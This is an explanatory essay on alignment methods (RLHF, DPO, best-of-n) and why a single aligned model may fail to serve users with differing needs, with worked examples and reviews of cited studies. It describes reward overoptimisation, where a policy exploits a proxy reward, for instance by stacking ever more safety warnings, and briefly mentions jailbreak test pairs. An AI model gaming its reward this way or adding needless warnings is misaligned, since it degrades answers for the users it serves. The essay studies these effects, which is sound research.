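# Why one aligned language model may generalise poorly across tasks: task variability, overfitting and reward overoptimisation

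## The argument and the terms it uses

A large language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a large body of text, then train it further so that its answers suit the people who use it. This further training is called alignment, and it usually produces one model that has to handle every request, from small talk to pharmacology questions. In *Collab*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICLR, Chakraborty, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) argue that a single aligned model often struggles with diverse tasks. They give two reasons. First, tasks differ in what makes an answer good. Some call for a long response and others for a short one, and some call for PhD-level reasoning and others for an explanation that anyone can follow. Second, alignment methods often "overfit to the distribution of training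 tasks or reward function", which limits the model's ability to generalise.

The two reasons appear in one short passage of the problem statement, before the proposed method, which switches between several aligned models within a single answer. Chakraborty and colleagues assert the reasons but do not test them. Their experiments use general chat data and do not vary the length or technical level that a task calls for. The case therefore rests on the works they cite, two on personalised models for the first reason and two on the defects of learned rewards for the second. What each work can prove depends on which part of alignment training it examines.

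### How developers align a model

In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from trial and reward, a language model is a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible answer $y$ a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$, given the prompt $x$. The standard way to align a policy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 as the canonical recipe in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. OpenAI first trained a model to imitate roughly 10,000 example answers, most of them by human writers. It then trained a second model, the reward model, on comparisons between answers to 33,000 prompts. Finally, it used reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts to train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

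The comparisons are the preference data. A labeller sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. To turn such choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. It supposes that every answer has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a labeller preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(r(x,y_2) - r(x,y_1)\big)}.$$

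Answers with equal rewards each win half the time, and an answer that is one point ahead wins about 73 per cent of the time. The reward model is a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, and training adjusts it to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula. The formula uses only the difference between two rewards. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that adding to the reward any amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy.

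Next the policy trains against the reward model. It answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the algorithm raises the probability of those that scored well. Because the reward model is only a stand-in for people's judgement, developers put a price on straying too far from the starting point. The objective is the expected reward minus $\beta$ times a KL divergence:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

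averaged over the training prompts. Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, the model as it stood before this stage. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two policies agree, it grows as the new policy concentrates on answers that the old one seldom gave, and its unit is the nat. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the reference, while a small one leaves it freer to pursue reward. Rafailov and colleagues give two grounds for the penalty. It keeps the policy among the kinds of answer on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

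The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short. Solve the equation for $r$, put the result into the objective, and the objective becomes $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{*})$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$. A divergence is never negative, so the best one can do is to make it zero, by choosing $\pi = \pi^{*}$.

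So alignment reweights the answers the reference policy could already give. As an invented example, suppose the reference policy gives a plain answer and a technical answer equal probability, and the reward model scores the plain one a point higher because 73 per cent of labellers chose it. With $\beta = 1$, the aligned policy gives the plain answer 73 per cent of the time, matching the share of labellers who chose it. This rises to 88 per cent with $\beta = 0.5$ and above 99.9 per cent with $\beta = 0.1$, so the technical answer almost disappears even though 27 per cent of labellers preferred it. The solution also applies to each prompt separately, but a real network trains on only a sample of prompts, and the formula guarantees nothing about how the network behaves on the rest.

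Best-of-$n$ sampling is an alternative to RLHF in which the model draws $n$ answers and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. The weights don't change, but the selected answers still drift from the reference policy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the formula $\log n - (n-1)/n$ for this drift, which gives about 1.8 nats for 16 draws and about 6 for a thousand.

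Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the invention of Rafailov and colleagues, does away with the separate reward model. They turn the exact solution round, so that it expresses the reward through the policy, and insert it into the Bradley–Terry formula. The awkward $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers and cancels. What remains is a loss that involves only the policy and the reference, for a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$:

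$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

with $\sigma$ the logistic function. The policy learns straight from the comparisons, and a reward function remains implicit in its probabilities.

In mathematics and programming, a program can often supply the reward by comparing the final result with a known solution or by running tests on the code. Lambert et al. named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in their 2024 work on the open model Tülu 3, and DeepSeek R1 made it famous. The checking program isn't trained on preference data, so it can't overfit to them. But it can check only what someone can write as a test, and nobody has a test for whether, for example, a frightened patient will understand an explanation.

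Finally, a developer can steer a model without retraining it. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that keeps the base model frozen and adds a small module to estimate, from an unfinished answer, how much reward the finished one will earn. These estimates influence the choice of each next token. The objective is again reward minus a KL penalty. Chakraborty and colleagues use "single agent" sometimes for a model decoded this way and sometimes for an ordinary fine-tuned model. In both cases, the agent is one aligned policy that answers alone, and it need not use tools.

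### The argument in premises

Stating the argument exactly requires two reward functions. The training reward is the one developers optimised a policy for. The target reward represents what the task calls for, and Chakraborty and colleagues let it come from almost any source, such as one person's taste, a set of rules, labels from a dataset or a published reward model. The reward gap is the largest difference between the two functions over all possible answers. This measure is slightly crude, because adding a constant bonus to every answer to a prompt would widen the gap without changing behaviour. With its unstated steps filled in, the argument runs as follows.

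1. Diverse tasks call for different answers, and so have different target rewards.
2. Alignment optimises a single agent for one training reward, on one distribution of prompts.
3. An agent optimised in this way cannot change its answers enough to suit a target reward far from its training reward.
4. Alignment methods also overfit to their training tasks and reward functions.
5. Overfitting of this kind lowers the quality of answers on other tasks.
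6. Therefore a single agent generalises poorly across diverse tasks.

The paper openly asserts that tasks differ and that alignment overfits. The rest is mostly implicit, and the weak points are there.

One paper cited for the obvious point that tasks differ is *Personalized Soups*, in which Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) worked with pairs of opposed preferences that *Collab*'s wording echoes: an answer for an elementary school pupil against one that only a PhD student in the field could follow, and a concise answer against one that omits no background. They used GPT-4 as the labeller, with one preference at a time, and trained a separate policy for each. They then averaged the weights of the policies whose preferences a user wanted to combine. They criticise standard RLHF because its reward model reflects the average labeller and does not account for two people wanting different answers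 to the same prompt, as they may.

That complaint is about unstated wishes. Jang and colleagues edited some of their test prompts to remove phrases that revealed the wish. A model that fails to infer what a user wants may still comply when told, and one method in their comparison did tell the model, by training a single policy with the preferences written into its prompts. Human judges favoured it over the averaged policies in 56 per cent of the comparisons that had a winner, while GPT-4, as judge, favoured the averaged policies by 53 to 47. On this evidence, one policy handles opposed preferences about as well as a blend of several, provided that it is told which preference applies.

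The other citation is less relevant. Woźniak, Koptyra and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Large Language Models*, tried to predict which emotions a particular annotator would find in a Reddit comment, and whether a particular annotator would call a comment on a news site unhealthy. Neither task concerns long or short answers, or expert and lay readers. Personalisation brought gains of up to 165 per cent. They personalised their fine-tuned models by adding a line to the prompt with the annotator's ID number. So here too, the remedy was to give a single model more information.

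Both works support the claim that people and tasks differ, but neither they nor the formulas show that a single policy cannot adapt. The reward $r(x,y)$ and the policy $\pi(y \mid x)$ both take the prompt as an input, so one training reward can favour a long answer to one prompt and a short answer to another.

The premise that a model is trained with one reward on one distribution of prompts is also out of date. It fits the InstructGPT recipe well enough. But according to Lambert, the last stage of DeepSeek R1's training already mixed program-checked rewards for reasoning problems with reward models for general requests, and several 2026 recipes first train a set of specialists and then merge them into one model. The result is still a single agent, but its training combines several rewards.

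### Four failures that go by one name

In statistics, overfitting means that a model matches its training sample so closely that it does worse on new data from the same source. In the argument against single agents, the word covers at least four problems, any of which can occur without the others. They have different causes, and fixing one may not help with the others.

A patient and a pharmacologist might both ask why clarithromycin and simvastatin should not be taken together, but they need different answers. Clarithromycin, an antibiotic, blocks an enzyme that breaks down simvastatin, a cholesterol drug. Simvastatin then builds up in the body and can damage muscle. The patient needs to know not to combine the two, what symptoms to watch for and whom to call. The pharmacologist wants the name of the enzyme (CYP3A4), how much the concentration of simvastatin rises and a list of statins that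 don't have this interaction.

Suppose that the labellers were members of the public, and that most of them chose the plain explanation. Even if the reward model learns their preference without error and the policy maximises it without error, the pharmacologist gets an explanation suited to patients, because the training reward differs from the pharmacologist's target reward. This is not overfitting, since the policy would serve the pharmacologist just as badly with unlimited comparisons from the same public. If the prompt does not mention who is asking, the reader's profession is hidden context, a fact that decides which answer is best but is missing from the prompt. Jang and colleagues studied this case.

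A reward model can also mispredict the preferences of the labellers it was trained on. For example, the preference data might contain only a handful of comparisons about antibiotics, and the winning answer in each might happen to end with a numbered list. A reward model that fits those comparisons too closely will score numbered lists higher, though they help neither the patient nor the pharmacologist, and it will predict the same labellers' next choices less accurately than before. This is reward overfitting, which is overfitting in the textbook sense, and it does harm before anyone trains a policy. In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) identify it by a rise in the reward model's error on comparisons held back from training, which can start after one pass through the data. Most developers therefore stop after one pass, as Lambert reports.

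Overoptimisation happens later, during policy training. Gao and colleagues call the learned score the proxy reward, and they call the standard it stands in for the gold reward. A policy is overoptimised when the proxy reward keeps rising but the gold reward, after an initial gain, falls. Suppose a reward model has learned that an explanation with a safety warning is better than one without, which was true of the answers it saw. Under hard optimisation, the policy adds more and more warnings, until the patient can no longer find the one about muscle pain and the pharmacologist has to search for the enzyme. The reward model may have passed every test on held-back comparisons, but those tests used the earlier kind of answer, and the policy now produces a kind that no labeller ever compared. The harm depends on how far the policy moves, so a developer can limit it by stopping training sooner,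 but stopping sooner would not make a reward for plain answers favour technical ones.

*Collab* cites Gao and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues for its claim that alignment overfits, and both works document these two problems with the reward model. Zhu and colleagues trace both problems to comparisons that appear too rarely in the data. But neither work examines a change of task. Gao and colleagues use one broad pool of instructions and the same large reward model as the gold standard in every experiment, while the theory of Zhu and colleagues reduces RLHF to a single prompt. Either problem makes a policy give worse answers on the task it was trained for, which is a good reason to distrust aligned models in general but a much weaker reason to expect one model to fail on many tasks where it would have succeeded on one.

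The fourth failure occurs when prompts differ from those used in training. Suppose the training reward is right for both readers, the reward model is accurate and the optimisation is moderate, but every training prompt is a tidy question about two drugs that states the reader's profession in its first line. A patient on five medicines then sends a rambling message about all of them, and a pharmacologist asks about "3A4 inhibition and statin exposure" without any introduction. The policy answers both badly, although the reward model would have scored a good answer to either highly. A test for this failure changes the prompts and keeps the reward fixed, whereas a test for a mismatch between training reward and target reward does the reverse. Overfitting to "the distribution of training tasks" must mean something like this. Rafailov and colleagues left open how well DPO policies generalise beyond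 their training distribution, and none of the works that Chakraborty and colleagues cite for their two reasons was designed to measure it.

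## When one policy can serve tasks that want different answers

Nothing in the mathematics of alignment stops a single policy from answering some prompts briefly and others at length. Suppose that each task $t$ has its own target reward $r_t$, and that the prompt always reveals the task, so that one can read it off as $t(x)$. A developer can then combine all the targets into one training reward:

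$$r(x,y) = r_{t(x)}(x,y).$$

Since the exact solution applies to each prompt separately, the best policy is

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r_{t(x)}(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

On a prompt from task $t$, this is the same policy that training on $r_t$ alone would have produced from the same reference policy. One policy with one reward function therefore loses nothing, however many tasks there are and however much they differ. The argument that a single agent must do badly because tasks differ needs a further premise.

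The proof assumes that the prompt reveals the task and that the network can represent and learn any function of the prompt. A real network may be too small, may have seen too few examples of a rare task, or may get worse at one task while it trains on another. Experiments have to measure these practical limits, and a larger model or more data may remove them. Hidden context is a harder obstacle, because more capacity, data or training can't add the deciding fact to a prompt that lacks it.

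Even hidden context does no harm if one answer suits everybody. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) describes when this holds for control problems. A policy that cannot observe the hidden conditions can still be near-optimal in all of them if they overlap enough, but otherwise it must lose at least a fixed amount in at least one. An answer about clarithromycin and simvastatin could open with two plain sentences for the patient and continue with the enzyme and the concentrations for the pharmacologist. But it could not satisfy both if one wanted a short answer and the other a long one.

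### A worked example

Suppose the user wants a short answer in 80 per cent of requests and a long one in the other 20 per cent. An answer of the wanted length scores 1 and any other scores 0. If the prompt shows which length the user wants, the policy can score 1 on every request. Otherwise, it can only choose one probability $p$ of giving a short answer. Its average score is then $p$ when the user wants a short answer, $1-p$ when the user wants a long one, and $0.2 + 0.6p$ overall.

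| Policy | Average score | Users who want short | Users who want long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length visible in the prompt | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hidden, always brief | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Hidden, brief 80% of the time | 0.68 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Hidden, brief half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The average is highest at $p = 1$, where the minority scores 0. The worse-off group scores the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$, which can't exceed 0.5.

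Standard alignment produces a policy close to the "always brief" row. Suppose the reference policy gives each length half the time, and let $\beta = 0.1$. When the policy can't see which length the user wants, a brief answer has an average reward of 0.8 and a long one 0.2. The optimal policy therefore makes a brief answer $e^{0.6/0.1} = e^{6}$, or about 403, times as likely as a long one, and answers briefly 99.75 per cent of the time. Users who want a long answer get one about once in 400 requests, whereas the reference policy gave them one half the time. When the policy can see which length the user wants, the same $\beta$ makes the right length $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely as the wrong one for both groups.

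That calculation assumes the reward model learned the average scores. If it learned instead from comparisons in which 80 per cent of labellers chose the short answer, the Bradley–Terry formula puts the short answer $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ points ahead. At $\beta = 0.1$ the odds become $4^{10}$, about a million to one.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, object to this effect, which occurs even when the reward model is perfect. The aligned policy reproduces the labellers' proportions only if $\beta = 1$ and the reference policy gives the answers equal probability. In their tests on Llama-2-7B, the reference policy usually gave one of two answers almost all the probability, perhaps because longer texts are less probable. They call the extreme case preference collapse and propose a different penalty that makes the policy match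 the proportions. In the worked example, matching the proportions (the third row of the table) gives nearly a third of requests the wrong length. Matching may be the right goal for a model that should reflect a spread of opinion, but it doesn't help a user who wanted one particular length.

The ceiling in the example comes from missing information, and adding models does not raise it. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, distinguish a lottery, which draws every user's answer from the same fixed distribution, from a policy, which may use information about the user. With two equally common types of user who each value only one of two answers, every lottery scores 1/2 on average, while a policy that is given the user's type scores 1. If the information is unrelated to what users want, the policy loses this advantage, because averaging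 it over all the information it might receive gives a lottery with the same result. *TTSE* (2026), on agents that revise their own rules, proves the same limit of 1/2 for two equally likely hidden conditions that require different actions.

Combining ten models that cannot see the condition produces another policy that cannot see it. Chakraborty and colleagues' switching method receives the target reward while generating text, so comparing it with a single agent is fair only if that agent also receives a description of what the task requires.

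### How often the deciding fact is missing

Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, took 3,580 queries from five datasets used to test language models, and used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge whether each needed more context. All three models flagged 1,881 of them, or 53 per cent, as needing it. The missing context included the desired length, the level of detail and the reader's expertise. One example is a question about how antibiotics work against bacteria, where a good answer depends on how much biology the reader knows. The share may be lower in everyday use, where an assistant can often see earlier messages.

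In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several people had judged the same pairs of answers. Leaving aside pairs on which everyone had at most a slight preference, labellers disagreed on 39 per cent of the pairs in one dataset and 24 per cent in the other. Verbosity played a part in 38 and 44 per cent of the sampled disagreements in the two datasets, and technical complexity in 10 per cent of each. So the contrast between long and short answers in *Collab* corresponds to a common disagreement, and the contrast between experts and lay readers to a rarer one. The reward models the researchers tested favoured one answer about as strongly when people disagreed as when they agreed.

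### What a reward model learns from mixed preferences

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out which answer a reward model ranks highest when labellers want different things. They use "hidden context" to mean any information that affects the labels but does not reach the reward model, such as the labeller's identity, instructions or mood. They assume a finite set of answers to one prompt, unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

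Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of comparisons in which answer $a$ beats answer $b$, with $p(a,a)$ set to one half. The Borda count of $a$ is its average share of wins:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{b \in A} p(a,b).$$

Their theorem states that a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a rule familiar from the theory of voting. The proof comes down to one equation. At the best fit, the number of wins that the model predicts for each answer equals the number it actually has:

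$$\sum_{b \in A} \sigma\big(\hat r(a) - \hat r(b)\big) = \sum_{b \in A} p(a,b).$$

The left side is the same increasing function of $\hat r(a)$ for every answer, so an answer with more wins must have a higher reward. The setup also allows a mild penalty on large rewards, which does not change the order.

Ranking answers by how many comparisons they win does not account for how strongly people prefer one answer to another. In the paper's hypothetical case, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly well-off customers. These customers prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so the chatbot mentions it less. The majority gains a little, but the poorer students lose much more.

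Borda count can even rank another answer above the one most users prefer. In another of their examples, 60 per cent of users value answer A at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Ninety per cent of users value B at 3 and the others value it at 1, while everyone values C at 2. A has the highest average value, and 60 per cent of users prefer it to both B and C. But 90 per cent of users prefer B to C, so B's Borda count is 0.60, above A's 0.57. The reward model therefore ranks B first, and a policy trained on it will favour B.

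A further theorem shows that better fitting cannot solve the problem in general. Suppose that answer A is worth 0 to everyone, while B is worth 3 to half the users and −1 to the other half. B is better on average. If B is instead worth 1 to half of them and −3 to the other half, A is better on average. In both cases half the users choose B, so a developer cannot tell from comparisons alone which answer has the higher average value. But this matters only if everyone has to get the same answer. If the policy is given which half a user belongs to, the comparisons within each half are enough to train it to give B to those who prefer it and A to the others.

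These results concern one reward function fitted to pooled comparisons. A single policy that treats all users alike can still do better if preferences are combined differently. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) reviews results on distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best possible policy's average value to that of the policy a method finds. If the policy must stay close to a reference policy, the distortion of Borda count grows exponentially as people's choices follow their true values more reliably. The distortion of maximal lotteries, a rule that looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats head to head, grows only linearly. Since both rules produce one policy for everybody, some of the damage must come from how the reward model adds up preferences.

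Siththaranjan and colleagues also found evidence for the conditional policy. They trained reward models on a dataset in which half the labels rewarded helpfulness and half rewarded harmlessness. They expected the two aims to conflict, but the models trained on both halves scored answers to dangerous requests for harmlessness and answers to ordinary requests for helpfulness. To create the conflict they wanted to study, the researchers had to use GPT-3.5 to relabel a random half of the data with the opposite aim, so that the prompt no longer indicated which aim applied.

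The conflict appeared in tests on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into harmful compliance. The reward model trained on the mixed labels scored the harmful answer higher in 25 per cent of pairs, compared with 4 per cent for a model trained on harmlessness alone. The same network handled the same two aims well only when the prompt showed which one applied.

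### The impossibility result for a single reward

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) state what they call an impossibility result. It is the closest thing in the literature to a proof that one aligned model cannot serve everyone. They divide labellers into groups, where group $u$ makes up a share $\eta(u)$ of the whole and has its own reward function. The reward model is given the prompt and the answers but not the labeller's group. With unlimited data, it learns the weighted average of the groups' choice probabilities, and a policy trained on this reward model is optimal for that average.

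The alignment gap of group $u$ is the value that the group loses by getting this policy instead of one trained on its own reward, with the KL penalty included in both cases. The theorem gives a lower bound on the gap:

$$\text{gap} \;\ge\; C\,\epsilon\,\big(1-\eta(u)\big)\,/\,\beta^{2}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ measures how much further the group's preferences are from some reference group's than any other group's are. The constant $C$ depends on the reward model and the policy. The reward model's scores must be a linear function of features of limited length, and the policy must give every answer at least some minimum probability. The bound grows as a group becomes smaller or more unusual.

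The proof has two steps. First, if a group's reward is far from the other groups' rewards, it is also far from the pooled reward, and this gap is larger when the group has less weight in the pool. Second, the KL penalty makes the objective curved, so a policy that is optimal for the pooled reward must lose some value under the group's own reward.

The second step contains errors. The proof reaches the squared distance between the rewards but then inserts a bound on the unsquared distance. Since $\epsilon(1-\eta(u))$ is at most 1, the published bound is larger than the argument supports. The proof also drops the normalising term $Z(x)$, although adding a constant to all rewards for a prompt changes the rewards without changing the policy.

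The qualitative conclusion survives, and the exact solution gives it directly. The loss for group $u$ is

$$\text{gap} = \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{pooled}} \,\|\, \pi_u^{*}\big),$$

which is positive whenever the pooled policy differs from the group's own optimum. In the worked example with $\beta = 0.1$, the gap is below 0.001 for users who want short answers and about 0.996 for users who want long ones, almost the whole of the score at stake.

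But this impossibility applies to a single reward function that does not take the group as an input. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues still train a single policy. Their method sorts labellers into clusters by their choices, fits a reward model to each cluster, and repeatedly updates the policy to improve the score of whichever group is worst off.

Their first experiment tests the pooled reward more than the single policy. They trained GPT-2 to write film reviews on preferences of which 80 per cent favoured positive reviews and 20 per cent favoured short ones. With one pooled reward, the model wrote positive reviews but did not keep them short. With the new method, its reviews were both positive and short. One policy could satisfy both groups because a review can be positive and short, and each group was indifferent to what the other wanted.

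The second experiment used directly opposed preferences, with Tulu2-7B as the base model and GPT-4 simulating the labellers. As in the work of Jang and colleagues, one group of labellers wanted school-level answers and the other wanted PhD-level ones. When the groups were equally large, the pooled reward model predicted the PhD-level group's choices with 70 per cent accuracy. When the school-level group was ten times larger, that accuracy fell to 42 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

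The single policy trained with the new method beat the base model in 57.5 per cent of comparisons by the first group's standard and 60 per cent by the second's. A policy trained on the pooled reward at a ratio of ten to one did so in 55 and 45 per cent. The test used only 50 prompts, so each figure is uncertain by about seven points. The difference for the minority is suggestive, but the other differences cannot be distinguished from noise. A policy that treats the worst-off group better may still not give each group what it wants. In the worked example, the fairest policy gets half of all answers wrong.

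### Supplying the missing fact

If the problem is a missing fact, the obvious solution is to supply it. The model can ask the user, someone can write the fact into the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation), or a developer can build a policy with an extra input that sets how much each quality should count.

A question is worth asking if the answer is likely to improve the score by more than the penalty for asking. In the worked example, a policy scores at most 0.8 without asking and 1 if it asks, before the penalty, so it should ask if the penalty is below 0.2. If users can correct a wrong guess, and each correction carries a penalty $k$, guessing "short" loses only $0.2k$ on average. Guessing is then better if correcting the guess takes no more effort than answering the question.

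Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant that weighs questions in this way and asks fewer when corrections are easy. They found that ordinary reasoning models do not adapt like this and ask fewer questions as their reasoning effort increases.

Telling a model to ask when in doubt does not seem to be enough. In experiments by Li, Wu and Meng (*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, 2026), models prompted this way either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing fact. The researchers therefore trained a model with separate rewards for knowing when to ask and for asking something useful. A question also helps only if the user can answer it. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a model for programming tasks that learned to ask relevant questions that the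 user could answer. It matched GPT-5's success rate while asking an average of 3.0 questions per task instead of 5.1.

Some models gain much more than others from being able to ask for clarification. In *LHAW* (2026), a test that removes information from long tasks, the chance to ask raised GPT-5.2's success rate on a set of programming problems by 22 percentage points to 91 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 79 per cent. Zhang and colleagues found that language models used as judges give lower scores to answers that ask for clarification, even where people disagree about which answer is better, so a developer who trains on these judgements will teach the policy to guess instead of asking.

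Writing the context into the system prompt requires no effort from the user at the time, but someone must know the context in advance. The context must also be a good guide to what the user wants. "The reader is a pharmacologist" is usually enough to decide how technical an answer about a drug should be, but it is little help in deciding how long the answer should be. The model must then act on the context, and Malaviya and colleagues found that models followed some kinds of context much better than others.

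*Harness Evolution as Learning* (2026) reports that explicit context was largely enough for simple preferences about how to follow instructions, but unreliable for preferences that depend on history or exact calculation, such as paying with the user's habitual card or keeping a running total of payments to one person. For those, extra software that does the calculation or corrects the action helped far more.

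The context should also be present in training, because a reward model trained without information about who was judging has already averaged the groups together. Brodkey and colleagues' algorithm includes the context in both stages. It trains one policy that takes a user's group memberships as input, using a single comparison from each user. Given enough data, it guarantees every group at once the best worst-case distortion that any method can guarantee for a population as a whole. The groups may overlap. If almost all members of a group share a favourite answer that the KL limit allows, the group gets close to the best result available to it.

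The number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the smallest group's share of users. If that group makes up a fifth of users, a guarantee for it takes about five times as many comparisons in total as the same guarantee for all users together. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had a distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under a method that ignored groups. The theory proves that a single policy can serve different groups, but only for one prompt with a fixed list of answers. It does not establish how well a language model will learn to do so over millions of prompts.

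The remaining approach gives the policy the trade-off as an input. A developer trains separate reward functions for qualities such as brevity and detail, then trains one policy $\pi(y \mid x, w)$ on the weighted sum $\sum_i w_i\, r_i(x,y)$ for many weights $w$. Xiao and colleagues mention one such method, the directional preference alignment of Wang et al. (2024).

In the worked example, if a short answer gets a reward of $w$ and a long one gets $1-w$, the odds in favour of a short answer are $e^{(2w-1)/\beta}$. At $w = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.1$, 99.75 per cent of answers are short, the same as under the pooled policy. Ordinary alignment, which pools the users, therefore amounts to fixing the weight at 0.8 for everybody. If the weight is an input instead, the same network can give long answers to a user who sets it to 0.

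For this to work, the developer needs a separate reward for every quality that matters, since adjusting the weights can't promote a quality that none of the rewards measures. Training must also cover the range of weights that people will use. Someone has to set the weights for each request, which is a burden for users who may not know what they want until they see an answer.

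## How well models adjust length and technical level

In theory, a single policy can give every task the kind of answer it needs, provided the prompt makes clear what is wanted. In practice, models can still get this wrong. If a user asks for 100 words on clarithromycin and gets 300, the model has failed to follow a stated requirement, and regular failures of this kind would be evidence that a single policy adapts badly. If the user wanted 100 words but did not mention length, the error comes from information missing from the prompt, and adding more models would not fix it.

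### The two studies that *Collab* cites

Jang and colleagues started from Tulu-7B, a small open model. They used three pairs of opposed preferences, about technical level, length and friendliness. Each simulated user held one preference from each pair, which gives eight combinations. To train the single policy that reads the preferences in its prompt, the researchers scored each answer on each of the user's three preferences and averaged the scores. They also tried the original model with the preferences in its prompt but no further training.

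The test used 50 prompts. Crowdworkers and GPT-4 separately compared two answers on each of the three preferences, and the answer that did better overall won. The table shows how often each method beat the original model, excluding ties, when the original model was not told the preferences.

| Method | Human judges | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF, no preferences stated | 53% | 55% |
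| Preferences in the prompt, no further training | 53% | 54% |
| One policy trained with preferences in the prompt | 63% | 53% |
| Averaged weights of separate policies | 61% | 60% |

According to the human judges, telling the untrained model what the user wanted helped very little, but training one policy to act on the same information helped considerably. GPT-4's judgments showed no such benefit from the training. Both trained methods also had an advantage over plain prompting, because the researchers chose which version of each policy to keep by its reward on the same 50 prompts. Friendliness counted as much as length or technical level, so the overall figures don't show which of the three the models adjusted well.

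Averaging separately trained policies makes it easier to add preferences. When Jang and colleagues added a sassy and a sarcastic style, the number of combinations rose to sixteen. They retrained the single policy on all sixteen, but the averaging method needed only two new policies. When GPT-4 compared the two methods' responses, it favoured averaging in 59 per cent of cases, excluding ties. This is a good reason to train policies separately if new preferences keep being added, though Jang and colleagues did not test whether a single policy could handle combinations it had never seen.

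Woźniak and colleagues got their largest gain with StableLM, a 3-billion-parameter model, on the news-site comments. Its F1 score, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how well the predicted labels match the annotator's own, rose from 17 to 45 when the prompt included the annotator's ID. Giving GPT-4 two examples of an annotator's earlier labels, without any training, raised its score from 25 to 31 on the news comments but left it at 27 on emotions. A few past choices may therefore be of little help in predicting a person's next one.

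### Obeying a stated length

Both studies used models that are now several generations old, and later work has tested length directly. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (Yuan, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) set limits that a model was unlikely to meet by accident. For each of 802 prompts, the limit was the word count of the shortest answer that three strong models gave when length wasn't mentioned. GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024 version) exceeded the limit in 49 per cent of its answers, Claude 3 Opus in 37 per cent and the much smaller Llama 3 8B Instruct in 7 per cent. GPT-4 Turbo did shorten its answers, from an average of 277 words without a limit to 187 with one, but often not by enough.

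The researchers then used ordinary preference data to train models to do better. For example, they made two new training examples from a pair of answers in which the longer one won. In one, the prompt states a length limit that both answers meet, and the longer answer still wins. In the other, the limit lies between the two lengths, so the shorter answer wins. The same network learns to prefer either answer depending on the prompt, which is the conditional reward the theory requires.

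Llama-2-70B exceeded the length limit in 66 per cent of answers after DPO on the original examples alone, but in only 7 per cent after DPO on the original and new examples together. When Yuan and colleagues cut every limit to a tenth, the violation rate rose to almost 100 per cent for the model trained on the original examples alone and stayed below 10 per cent for the one trained on both sets. The added training did little harm on prompts without a limit, where the win rates of the four models trained this way differed by about three points at most from those after ordinary DPO. The high violation rates of 2024 therefore reflect a gap in the training data more than a limit on what one policy can learn.

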